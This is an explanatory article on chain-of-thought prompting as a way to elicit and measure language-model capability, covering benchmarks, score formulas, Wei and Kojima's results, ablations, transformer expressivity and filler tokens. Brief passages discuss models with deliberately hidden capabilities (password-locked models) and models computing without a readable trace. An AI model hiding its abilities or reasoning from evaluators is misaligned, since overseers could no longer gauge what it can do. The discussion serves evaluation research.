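# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting as a way to elicit model capability: how it is evaluated and what it misses

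## What it means to elicit and measure a model's capability

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting helps a language model solve problems that take several steps. The user shows the model a few problems with their solutions written out step by step, then adds a new problem, and the model continues in the same style. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and evaluators began using it to find out what a model can do. The score depends on the model, but also on which solved problems the evaluators picked, how they worded the instructions, how the software chose each word of the output, and how a scoring program found the answer in it, so a low score may reflect the test setup rather than the model's ability.

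Elicitation is any effort after training to get a model to show what it can do. Prompting is one form. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also lists giving the model tools such as a Python interpreter, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. An evaluator who skips them can badly underestimate a model's capability.

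### Language models, prompts and decoding

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, whose values come from training. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token. To produce text, software picks one token, adds it to the list and runs the function again.

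A prompt is the text given to a model. An exemplar is a solved example that the evaluator places in the prompt before the test question. Few-shot prompting uses several exemplars, and zero-shot prompting uses none. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In direct answering, the model gives the answer without writing any steps first. The difference matters because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a subtotal it has written is available for later steps.

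Greedy decoding, which evaluators also call temperature 0, always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the temperature controls how varied the output is. Suppose a model is about to write its answer and gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "27" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding produces 9 every time. Sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, produces 27 in about four runs out of ten.

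### GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K is one of two sets of mathematics problems that recur in research on chain-of-thought prompting. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a worked solution in ordinary language. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Most of the problems are for training, and the test set contains 1,319, by the count in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). When Cobbe's team had contractors solve problems again as a final check, the contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of them, so even a perfect solver might score a percentage point or two below 100%.

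*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder benchmark, MATH, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The reference solutions put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so a program can find it and check for an exact match, after applying rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks's team gave 20 problems to several university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The largest GPT-3 model of the time, prompted with exemplars, scored 5.2% on the test set.

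Those model scores are now out of date. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes how newer datasets have moved past school and competition problems toward research mathematics. GSM8K and MATH still matter for studying elicitation because so many of the experiments that vary the prompt or the decoding used them.

### The measurement as a pipeline

One of the examples in Wei's paper shows the whole procedure. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the question is how many it has now. In the prompt, the evaluator places an exemplar before this question, about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The exemplar's solution works out that the cans hold 6 balls, adds 5 and 6, and ends with "the answer is 11". The model follows the same pattern, calculating 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, and ends with "the answer is 9". The evaluation program extracts the 9 using a rule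 such as "take the number that follows the words *the answer is*", compares it with the reference answer, also 9, and records a 1.

When the exemplar gave the answer 11 without the steps, the model answered 27, so the program would record a 0 for the same model and the same question.

For a benchmark of $n$ questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ with reference answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the score is

$$S(M,c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,e_c(o_i)=a_i\,\big],\qquad o_i = \text{the output of } M \text{ on prompt } w_c(q_i) \text{ under decoding rule } d_c .$$

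$M$ is the model and $c$ is the configuration, which includes the wrapper $w_c$ (instructions and exemplars, in a given order), the decoding rule $d_c$, the extraction rule $e_c$ and the inference budget (the tokens, attempts and tools that the model may use). The bracket equals 1 when the extracted answer matches and 0 otherwise, so $S$ is the share of questions that the program marks as correct. If $c^{*}$ is a better configuration for the same model, the elicitation gap is $S(M,c^{*})-S(M,c)$.

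The line between a model and its configuration is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw it at the core function that maps tokens to numbers. They treat the temperature, the sampling rule and even the program that cuts text into tokens as background conditions of the test. This fits how evaluators work, since they vary these settings and still speak of one model. It also means that outsiders often do not know the full configuration, because companies may add instructions or content filters to a commercial model that its users cannot see.

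Changing only the decoding rule, with the model's parameters fixed, can change $S$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. With sampling at temperature 1, the expected score is two thirds. With greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly when that probability is above one half and incorrectly when it is below, so the expected score rises to three quarters.

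Published results often leave out $c$. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a ready-made version of the benchmark for the British government's evaluation software, runs from a command that specifies only the test and the model and leaves every other setting at its default. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited the academic literature on language models. They found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can write a long chain of thought before they answer, disclosed whether that reasoning was switched on. They argue that a claim about capability reported without its settings is really a claim about a test configuration.

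The formula also averages over only the questions the evaluator asked, while a capability claim usually covers far more. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that test results can support the broader claim only in some cases. A random sample of questions can support an estimate of average performance on the population it came from. A claim that a model adds every pair of numbers correctly is harder to support, because the model's errors may all be in a small set of untested cases. No practical number of tests can rule that out in general unless the evaluator knows something about the model's structure.

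### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for describing what a test may have missed. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task, which can depend heavily on the prompt and the format. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt. A capability is hidden from a particular party, such as the developer or an outside auditor, if such a prompt exists but that party does not know it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but known to a user who found the right wording by chance.

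The word "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the ability. Greenblatt's team gives the example of translating single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because a model that can only look up and copy words would then pass. Without this condition, almost any model would count as having almost any ability that fits into a prompt.

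The boundary is clear at the extremes and blurry between them, and Greenblatt's team calls its account informal. A solved problem about tennis balls looks like a reasonable exemplar for a problem about apples, because it does not contain the answer. An exemplar that gave the one formula a hard question depends on would be closer to the dictionary.

In the notation above, with $R$ for the set of reasonable configurations and $\tau$ for the level of performance that counts as success, a model possesses a capability when

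$$\max_{c\in R} S(M,c)\ \ge\ \tau .$$

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by average performance over a range of prompts, rather than the maximum. The average must clear the threshold, and the behaviour must persist under small changes of wording. If a model solves 90% of problems under one prompt and 10% under each of nine others, its maximum is 90% and its average is 18%. With a threshold of one half, it has the capability under Greenblatt's definition but not under this one. The average is a better guide to what ordinary users will get, but the maximum is more suitable for assessing misuse, since a person who wants a harmful answer needs only one prompt that works.

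*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an even broader conception, in which a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. Greenblatt's definition is narrower because it covers only prompting. It leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning (further training that changes the parameters) would bring out.

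Because the definition uses a maximum over $R$, success is stronger evidence than failure. One configuration with a high score is enough to show that the maximum is high. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that a system that completes a task has the capability, and that the demonstration sets a lower bound on what the system can do. A low score from one configuration doesn't rule out a higher score from another member of $R$. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

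Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a failure of this kind in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, with and without the official chat template, a fixed wrapper of markers around the user's message. The template lowered the score substantially. Further training then appeared to improve the model, even though the rewards were random. Most of the gain only brought the model up to the score it had reached before that training, without the template and with greedy decoding.

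More trials help with only part of the problem. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as a statistical hypothesis that the true success rate lies below a threshold $p_0$, which the evaluator tests with independent trials. If all $n$ trials fail, the evaluator can conclude at the usual 5% level that the rate is below $p_0$ when $(1-p_0)^n\le 0.05$. For a threshold of 1%, this takes 299 failures in a row. They find that several widely cited negative results rest on too little data for the policy claims attached to them. Even 299 failures with one prompt bound the success rate only for that prompt. A better prompt may still exist, which is why Greenblatt's team tested elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities.

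### Why a score is not a strict lower bound

Sampling error, lucky guesses and memorised test items can each inflate a model's score, so a score of 80% does not prove that the model can solve at least 80% of such problems.

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ questions is

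$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs from $s-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ to $s+1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. For a score of 80% on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the interval is about 78% to 82%. On 100 questions it is 72% to 88%. The bottom of the interval is a safer claim than the score. Elicitation adds a complication, since an evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result has partly selected for luck. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another avoids this.

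Guessing matters most in multiple-choice tests, where picking at random among four options yields 25%. A blind guess rarely hits the numerical answer to a GSM8K problem, but faulty reasoning sometimes does. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which the model LaMDA 137B had reached the right answer, and found two that were right by coincidence. Such coincidences have a small effect on scores when the model gets one attempt per problem, but the effect can be large when it gets many. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets a minimum probability of success, below which a correct answer does not count as a stable capability. The right minimum depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

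Memorisation can distort scores more, because it can affect a large share of a benchmark, and adding questions of the same kind does not reduce its effect. Wu and colleagues tested for it by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The natural explanation is that Qwen's training data contained the older problems and their answers.

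GSM8K shows signs of the same trouble. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination detector to four small open models and reports that the detector flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of GSM8K problems, depending on the model, but none in a variant that redefines the arithmetic operators. The paper takes this as proof that the models had memorised the original text. That is plausible, but the evidence falls a little short of proof because redefining an operator changes the task as well as the wording.

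Wu's team attributes much of Qwen's higher score without the chat template to recall of the test problems, rather than to ability that the template had suppressed. To measure ability without recall, they generated new arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. On these, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily as the number of calculation steps grew.

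## The original method: eight worked examples and greedy decoding

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting by comparing two versions of one prompt. For the first, they wrote step-by-step solutions to eight short arithmetic problems by hand and placed the problems and solutions before each test question. The baseline, which they call standard prompting, used the same eight problems with only their final answers.

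The team did not tune the exemplars, and it used the same eight for four of its five arithmetic benchmarks. For the fifth, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems called AQuA, it used four exemplars from the benchmark's training data. A 1,024-token input limit kept the number of exemplars at eight. The exemplars take one or two steps to solve, while GSM8K problems take two to eight, so the models often had to write longer solutions than any in the prompt.

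The experiments covered five model families: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The team fine-tuned none of them and used greedy decoding throughout. For LaMDA, the team averaged scores over five random orders of the exemplars. The order made little difference, so they used only one for the other models to save computing time.

### Results by model size and problem length

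These are the GSM8K scores that Wei's team reports for the larger models in each family. The GPT-3 sizes are the team's presumption.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
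| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The previous best result on GSM8K was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe's team had fine-tuned on the benchmark's training problems and combined with a verifier, a second model that ranks candidate solutions. PaLM's lead of about two points over that system is within sampling error for 1,319 questions, but its gain of 39 points over direct answering is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

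Wei's team concluded that the method helps only models of around 100 billion parameters and harms most models below 10 billion. The first threshold is approximate, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already tripled its score with it. Larger models also received more training compute, so size itself may not be the cause. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and were weaker at arithmetic. They also often repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion, which left no final answer for the scoring program to find. Some of their losses may come from the answer format.

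To see what changed with model size, the team read 45 errors made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. It classed 20 as misunderstandings of the problem, 18 as missing a step and 7 as something else. The largest PaLM corrected a substantial share of each kind.

The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. MAWPS, another of the arithmetic benchmarks, separates easy problems from harder ones. On its one-step problems, written reasoning lowered GPT-3's score from 90.9% to 88.8% and left the largest PaLM at 94.1%. On the multi-step subset, GPT-3 rose from 33.8% to 91.7% and PaLM from 42.2% to 94.7%. The one-step results show that the method can lower a score by a few points when a model already does well without it. Because both models started above 90% and had little room to improve, these results do not show whether written steps would help a model that does poorly on one-step problems.

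Outside arithmetic, the results varied more. The largest PaLM model rose from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on CSQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CSQA.

Two artificial tasks tested whether models could apply a procedure to inputs longer than those in the exemplars. In the first, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The exemplars used two-word names. With a chain of thought, the largest PaLM model solved about 99% of two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. When it answered directly, it solved only 7.6% of two-word names. The largest LaMDA model's accuracy with a chain of thought fell much faster, from 77.5% on two words to 13.5% on four.

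In the second task, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. When there were as many people as in the exemplars, writing out the steps raised LaMDA's score from 49.0%, which is chance, to 99.6%, while the largest PaLM could already answer directly. With more people, direct answering failed for PaLM too, and chain of thought still helped, but less reliably.

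Wei's team calls these toy tasks, because at the original length the exemplars supply the whole solution procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new names. Results on the longer inputs are harder to interpret as measurements of ability. A model that fails on four-word names may be unable to follow the procedure that far, or it may be copying the length of the exemplars too closely. Four-word exemplars would help separate the two explanations.

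### Three ablations

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. Wei's team tried three replacements for the chain of thought. The table gives scores for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model. The team did not run the equation version on the letter task.

| What the prompt asks for | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
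| Full chain of thought, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| Equation only, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |

The equation-only version tests whether written reasoning helps just because it produces an equation to evaluate. On GSM8K, this doesn't explain the gain. In one example, a man scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second. When prompted to write only an equation, LaMDA produced 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. With a full chain of thought, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and added the two halves to get 9. On MAWPS, where many problems take one or two steps, the equation alone gave about half the gain of a full chain of thought.

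The dots version tested whether a model benefits simply from processing more tokens before it answers. The model wrote as many dots as the equation had characters, and its score stayed close to the baseline. This rules out a benefit from that many empty tokens in that model. But an equation is usually much shorter than a chain of thought, so the ablation did not match all the extra computation that a chain of thought provides.

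When the reasoning comes after the answer, the prompt still contains the worked solutions, but the model's own steps cannot affect its answer. This version did not help, and on the letter task the score fell to zero. The benefit therefore depends on what the model writes before it answers, not only on the exemplars helping it recall relevant knowledge.

All three results come from models that were weak by later standards. LaMDA gained only eight points on GSM8K, while PaLM's largest model gained much more.

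### What 50 right and 50 wrong answers contained

Few of the 50 correct LaMDA solutions that the team read were right by coincidence. The main text of the paper gives the number as two, but the appendix has only one. In that one, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. LaMDA calculated 12 for each group that left and then answered 12 without subtracting, which happens to be the correct remainder. A few other solutions had small flaws, such as an equation with a missing term, but their logic was sound.

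The team also read 50 randomly chosen wrong answers to GSM8K problems and sorted them by the smallest change that would make the solution correct:

- In 8%, the only fault was the arithmetic, such as 3 × 25 × 8 = 300.
- In 16%, the words described the right approach but an equation contained a wrong number.
- In 22%, one step was missing.
- The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting. Almost all of these involved a misunderstanding of the problem, and some also contained statements that did not follow from earlier ones.

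The team tried an easy form of elicitation to address the arithmetic errors. A Python program recalculated the equations in each chain of thought and passed the corrected values on to later equations. LaMDA's score rose from 14.3% to 17.8%. If arithmetic alone had caused 8% of all its wrong answers, as in the sample of 50, the gain should have been nearly twice as large, but a sample that small could account for the difference. The largest PaLM model's score rose from 56.9% to 58.6%.

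Nearly half of LaMDA's sampled failures were close to a correct solution, but a scoring program gives them the same zero as an incoherent answer. These near misses do not show that LaMDA could have solved the problems with a better prompt, because a missing step may be an accident of one greedy run or something the model omits every time.

### Why written steps can add ability

The models in these experiments are transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. A transformer passes its tokens through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions through an operation called attention and then transforms the result. All positions can do this at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can depend on one another before the model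 produces its next token, and this limit is the same for hard and easy questions.

When a model writes a token, the output of its last layer becomes a new input to the first, and the computation continues from there. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can therefore run about $L(T+1)$ layers in sequence, compared with $L$ if it answers at once. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) concludes that a chain of thought should be necessary for tasks that need a lot of serial computation.

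Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Given a row of five cups and a list of $n$ instructions that each rearrange them, the problem is to decide whether the cups end in their original order. In their theorem, they compare transformers whose number of layers stays fixed as $n$ grows.

- With written steps, there are transformers that solve the problem for every $n$ after writing a number of tokens proportional to $n$. They can store each number with a fixed number of bits. The list of numbers that represents each token needs to grow only in proportion to $\log n$.
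- Without written steps, no such transformers solve the problem for every $n$. This holds even if the lists grow as fast as any chosen power of $n$ and the precision of each number grows in proportion to $\log n$ bits.

The second half assumes that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is strictly smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which is a standard conjecture. Both are classes of problems that logic circuits can solve without becoming unmanageably large. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits have a fixed depth, however long the input, and may use gates that take a majority vote over many inputs. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with $\log n$. Under the theorem's conditions, a transformer that answers without written steps is no more powerful than a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit. The cup problem is among the hardest in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so if such a transformer could solve it, the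 two classes would be the same.

The proof of the first half relies on the fact that any circuit can be listed gate by gate. The transformer writes the output of one gate per token, looking up the two earlier values that each gate needs. For the cups, the natural chain of thought is the arrangement after each instruction.

The theorem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and it allows different parameters for each input length. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options, but with them even shallow models learned the task. To test whether the improvement came only from having more to learn from during training, the team added a control in which models received the intermediate results as training targets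 but could not write them before answering. Those models did not solve the task well either.

What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and tracks which of a fixed set of states it is in. If the number can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their constructions use a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual architecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the choice of attention type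 or numerical precision can significantly change what a transformer can compute.

These results apply only indirectly to Wei's experiments because they concern inputs that grow without limit. A GSM8K problem takes at most eight steps, and a model with dozens of layers may well have enough depth for that. Lack of depth also cannot explain LaMDA's failure on the coin task, which requires deciding whether the number of flips is odd or even. This can be computed in parallel, and Li's team found that a single layer is enough to learn it, yet LaMDA did no better than chance with just two people flipping the coin until it could write out its steps. It had apparently not learned a reliable way to do the task in one pass, although it had the skills to do it in writing.

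### Filler tokens in older and newer models

Li's team also uses its theory to explain Wei's ablation with dots. A dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer, so writing one does not extend the chain of dependent operations.

Dots can still add parallel computation, because every extra position has its own set of calculations in each layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) contrasts this "wider" computation with deeper computation, and ranks such tokens as strictly less powerful than a chain of thought. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that an idealised transformer with blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, as long as the number of tokens grows no faster than some power of the input length. Under the usual conjecture, the cup problem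 is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so adding dots within that limit would not let the transformer solve it.

Early tests on large models agreed with Wei's ablation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought with strings of dots on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The strings ranged from empty to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question, which removes the doubt about length in Wei's ablation. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on some. A real chain of thought had raised the same model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%.

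Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that the transformer architecture allows a model to use dots for computation. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short string of digits, and the addition ignores carries. The model can do this work in parallel by adding one pair of items at each dot, then checking in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum. It reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed on the longer lists without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training data included chains of thought that broke the problem into independent parts. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary human reasoning, did not work.

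Given that result, Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots. Some more recent models do, without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five exemplars that contained filler. The models had to answer without written reasoning. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72%. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on a letter task but did not improve on addition.

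Two of the team's findings count against the idea that the dots work only as a cue that the question deserves care, as a change of wording can. First, filler placed before the question did not help, although it would be just as visible as a cue. Second, the team took pairs of questions that asked for the same number to be added to different facts, and copied the model's stored calculations at the dot positions from one question into the run for the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question it copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dot positions therefore held information about the particular question.

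Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values from those positions. When a question required the sum of two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. For the equations, the calculations looked more like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. This fits the theoretical account of wider computation.

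They also describe earlier tests of commercial models. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%. In their own tests, Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, improved when they suppressed its reasoning and gave it filler instead.

Wei's conclusion about dots holds for LaMDA and PaLM but not for language models in general. Asking a model for a direct answer can also understate its ability. DeepSeek V3's score on the equations nearly doubled with the same parameters and no written reasoning, so an evaluator who only asked for the answer would have measured about half of what the model could do without writing out its reasoning. This matters to researchers who want to know how much a model can work out without leaving a readable trace. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*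 measures that ability on 43 benchmarks, expressed as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

### One sentence in place of the exemplars

A few months after Wei's first results, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the exemplars. They gave the model the question and began its answer with "Let's think step by step." The model continued with a chain of thought. They then gave it the question and the chain of thought, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as the answer. This second prompt replaces one function of the exemplars, showing the model how to end its answer in a form that a program can find.

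Their main model was text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version that Wei's team had also used, with greedy decoding. These are its scores on GSM8K and on MultiArith, the multi-step part of MAWPS:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, direct answering | 10.4% | 17.7% |
| No exemplars, "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight exemplars, direct answering | 15.6% | 33.8% |
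| Eight exemplars with chains of thought | 48.7% | 93.0% |

One general sentence thus gave most of the gain that Wei's team had obtained with hand-written solutions, and it did far better than eight exemplars with bare answers. On GSM8K, it raised the largest PaLM model's score from 12.5% to 43.0%, compared with 56.9% with worked exemplars. The models could evidently write useful steps without worked exemplars, although these still added eight points on GSM8K for GPT-3 and about 14 for PaLM.

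Results on other tasks split much as Wei's did. The sentence raised accuracy on four-word letter concatenation from 0.2% to 57.6%, did little for simple arithmetic, and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA (CSQA in Wei's paper) from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Some baseline scores depended heavily on the phrase used to prompt the final answer. On the coin task, direct answering scored 12.8% with the team's tailored phrase and 53.8% with a plain "The answer is". Random guessing gives about 50%, so the lower score reflects the phrase more than the model's ability. Step-by-step reasoning improved the score by 79 points with the tailored phrase and 34 with the plain one. On GSM8K, the choice of phrase made little difference.

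### Whether chain-of-thought scores are lower bounds too

Wei's team concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what large language models can do. The same PaLM model solved 17.9% of grade-school math problems with standard prompting and 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, so the first score reflected less than a third of the model's demonstrated ability.

The same reasoning applies to the 56.9%, which is also the score of one configuration. Wei's own experiments suggest as much. Adding a calculator raised the score slightly. On a separate task, reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. Kojima's team notes that other researchers later raised PaLM's GSM8K score to 74.4% by sampling many chains of thought and taking the most common answer.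 Wei's team also asked which other prompting methods might expand the range of tasks that models can solve.

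## What the exemplars contribute: reasoning, pattern or answer format

Kojima's team got most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by adding one sentence to the prompt instead of exemplars, which raises the question of what exemplars add. There are three main accounts. The first is that the model learns from the exemplars how to reason about the problem. The second is that it copies their pattern, such as a sentence about each quantity followed by an equation, and fills it in with abilities it already has. The third is that the exemplars only show the model how to present its answer so that the scoring program can find it.

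Researchers can separate the accounts by corrupting the exemplars or changing the scoring program, because the predictions differ:

| Change | If the model learns reasoning | If it copies a pattern | If it learns the answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the steps wrong but keep their shape | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the steps but keep the closing phrase | Score falls | Score falls | Little change |
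| Accept correct answers in any format | Exemplars still help | Exemplars still help | Exemplars stop helping |

More than one account can be true, since a model might copy a pattern on one task and learn a rule on another.

### Corrupted exemplars in older models

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided each exemplar into three components and changed them one at a time. Symbols are the items the model reasons about, such as the numbers in a word problem. Patterns are the structures that combine symbols, such as equations. Text is everything else. The main experiments used the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and GPT-3 and Codex gave similar results. The tasks were solving GSM8K math problems, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, working out dates, and sorting digits.

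| Exemplars | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 10.1% | 71.1% | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 27.4% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 60.6% |
| Placeholders instead of symbols | 25.7% | 92.1% | 37.4% | 61.8% |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4% | 46.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| No patterns | 21.5% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| Patterns without text | 10.0% | 74.1% | 33.5% | – |

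On GSM8K, replacing the numbers in the exemplars with Greek letters lowered PaLM's score by less than two points, even though the solutions then contained equations such as "α + λ = π". False equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 lowered it by three points. PaLM was evidently not learning arithmetic from the exemplars. But equations without any text brought no gain, as in Wei's ablation with LaMDA. For example, when asked how much a crocodile will grow in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4 years, PaLM with equation-only exemplars multiplied 8 by 13 and answered 104. With full exemplars, it first calculated that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year and then answered 26.

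In another version, the exemplar's question was about Shawn's toys, but its solution was about Teddy's cookies. PaLM's GSM8K score fell to 16.6%, and the model copied this kind of mismatch, for example by writing about sweaters when the question was about apples.

False exemplars did more damage on the sports task, where each exemplar gives the athlete's sport and the activity's sport and answers "yes" if the two match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put in the wrong sport, PaLM scored 46.0%, which is below chance and far below its score with no steps. The reasoning account predicts this result. PaLM could already add, so false sums did little damage, but it probably got the rule for turning two facts into a yes or no from the exemplars.

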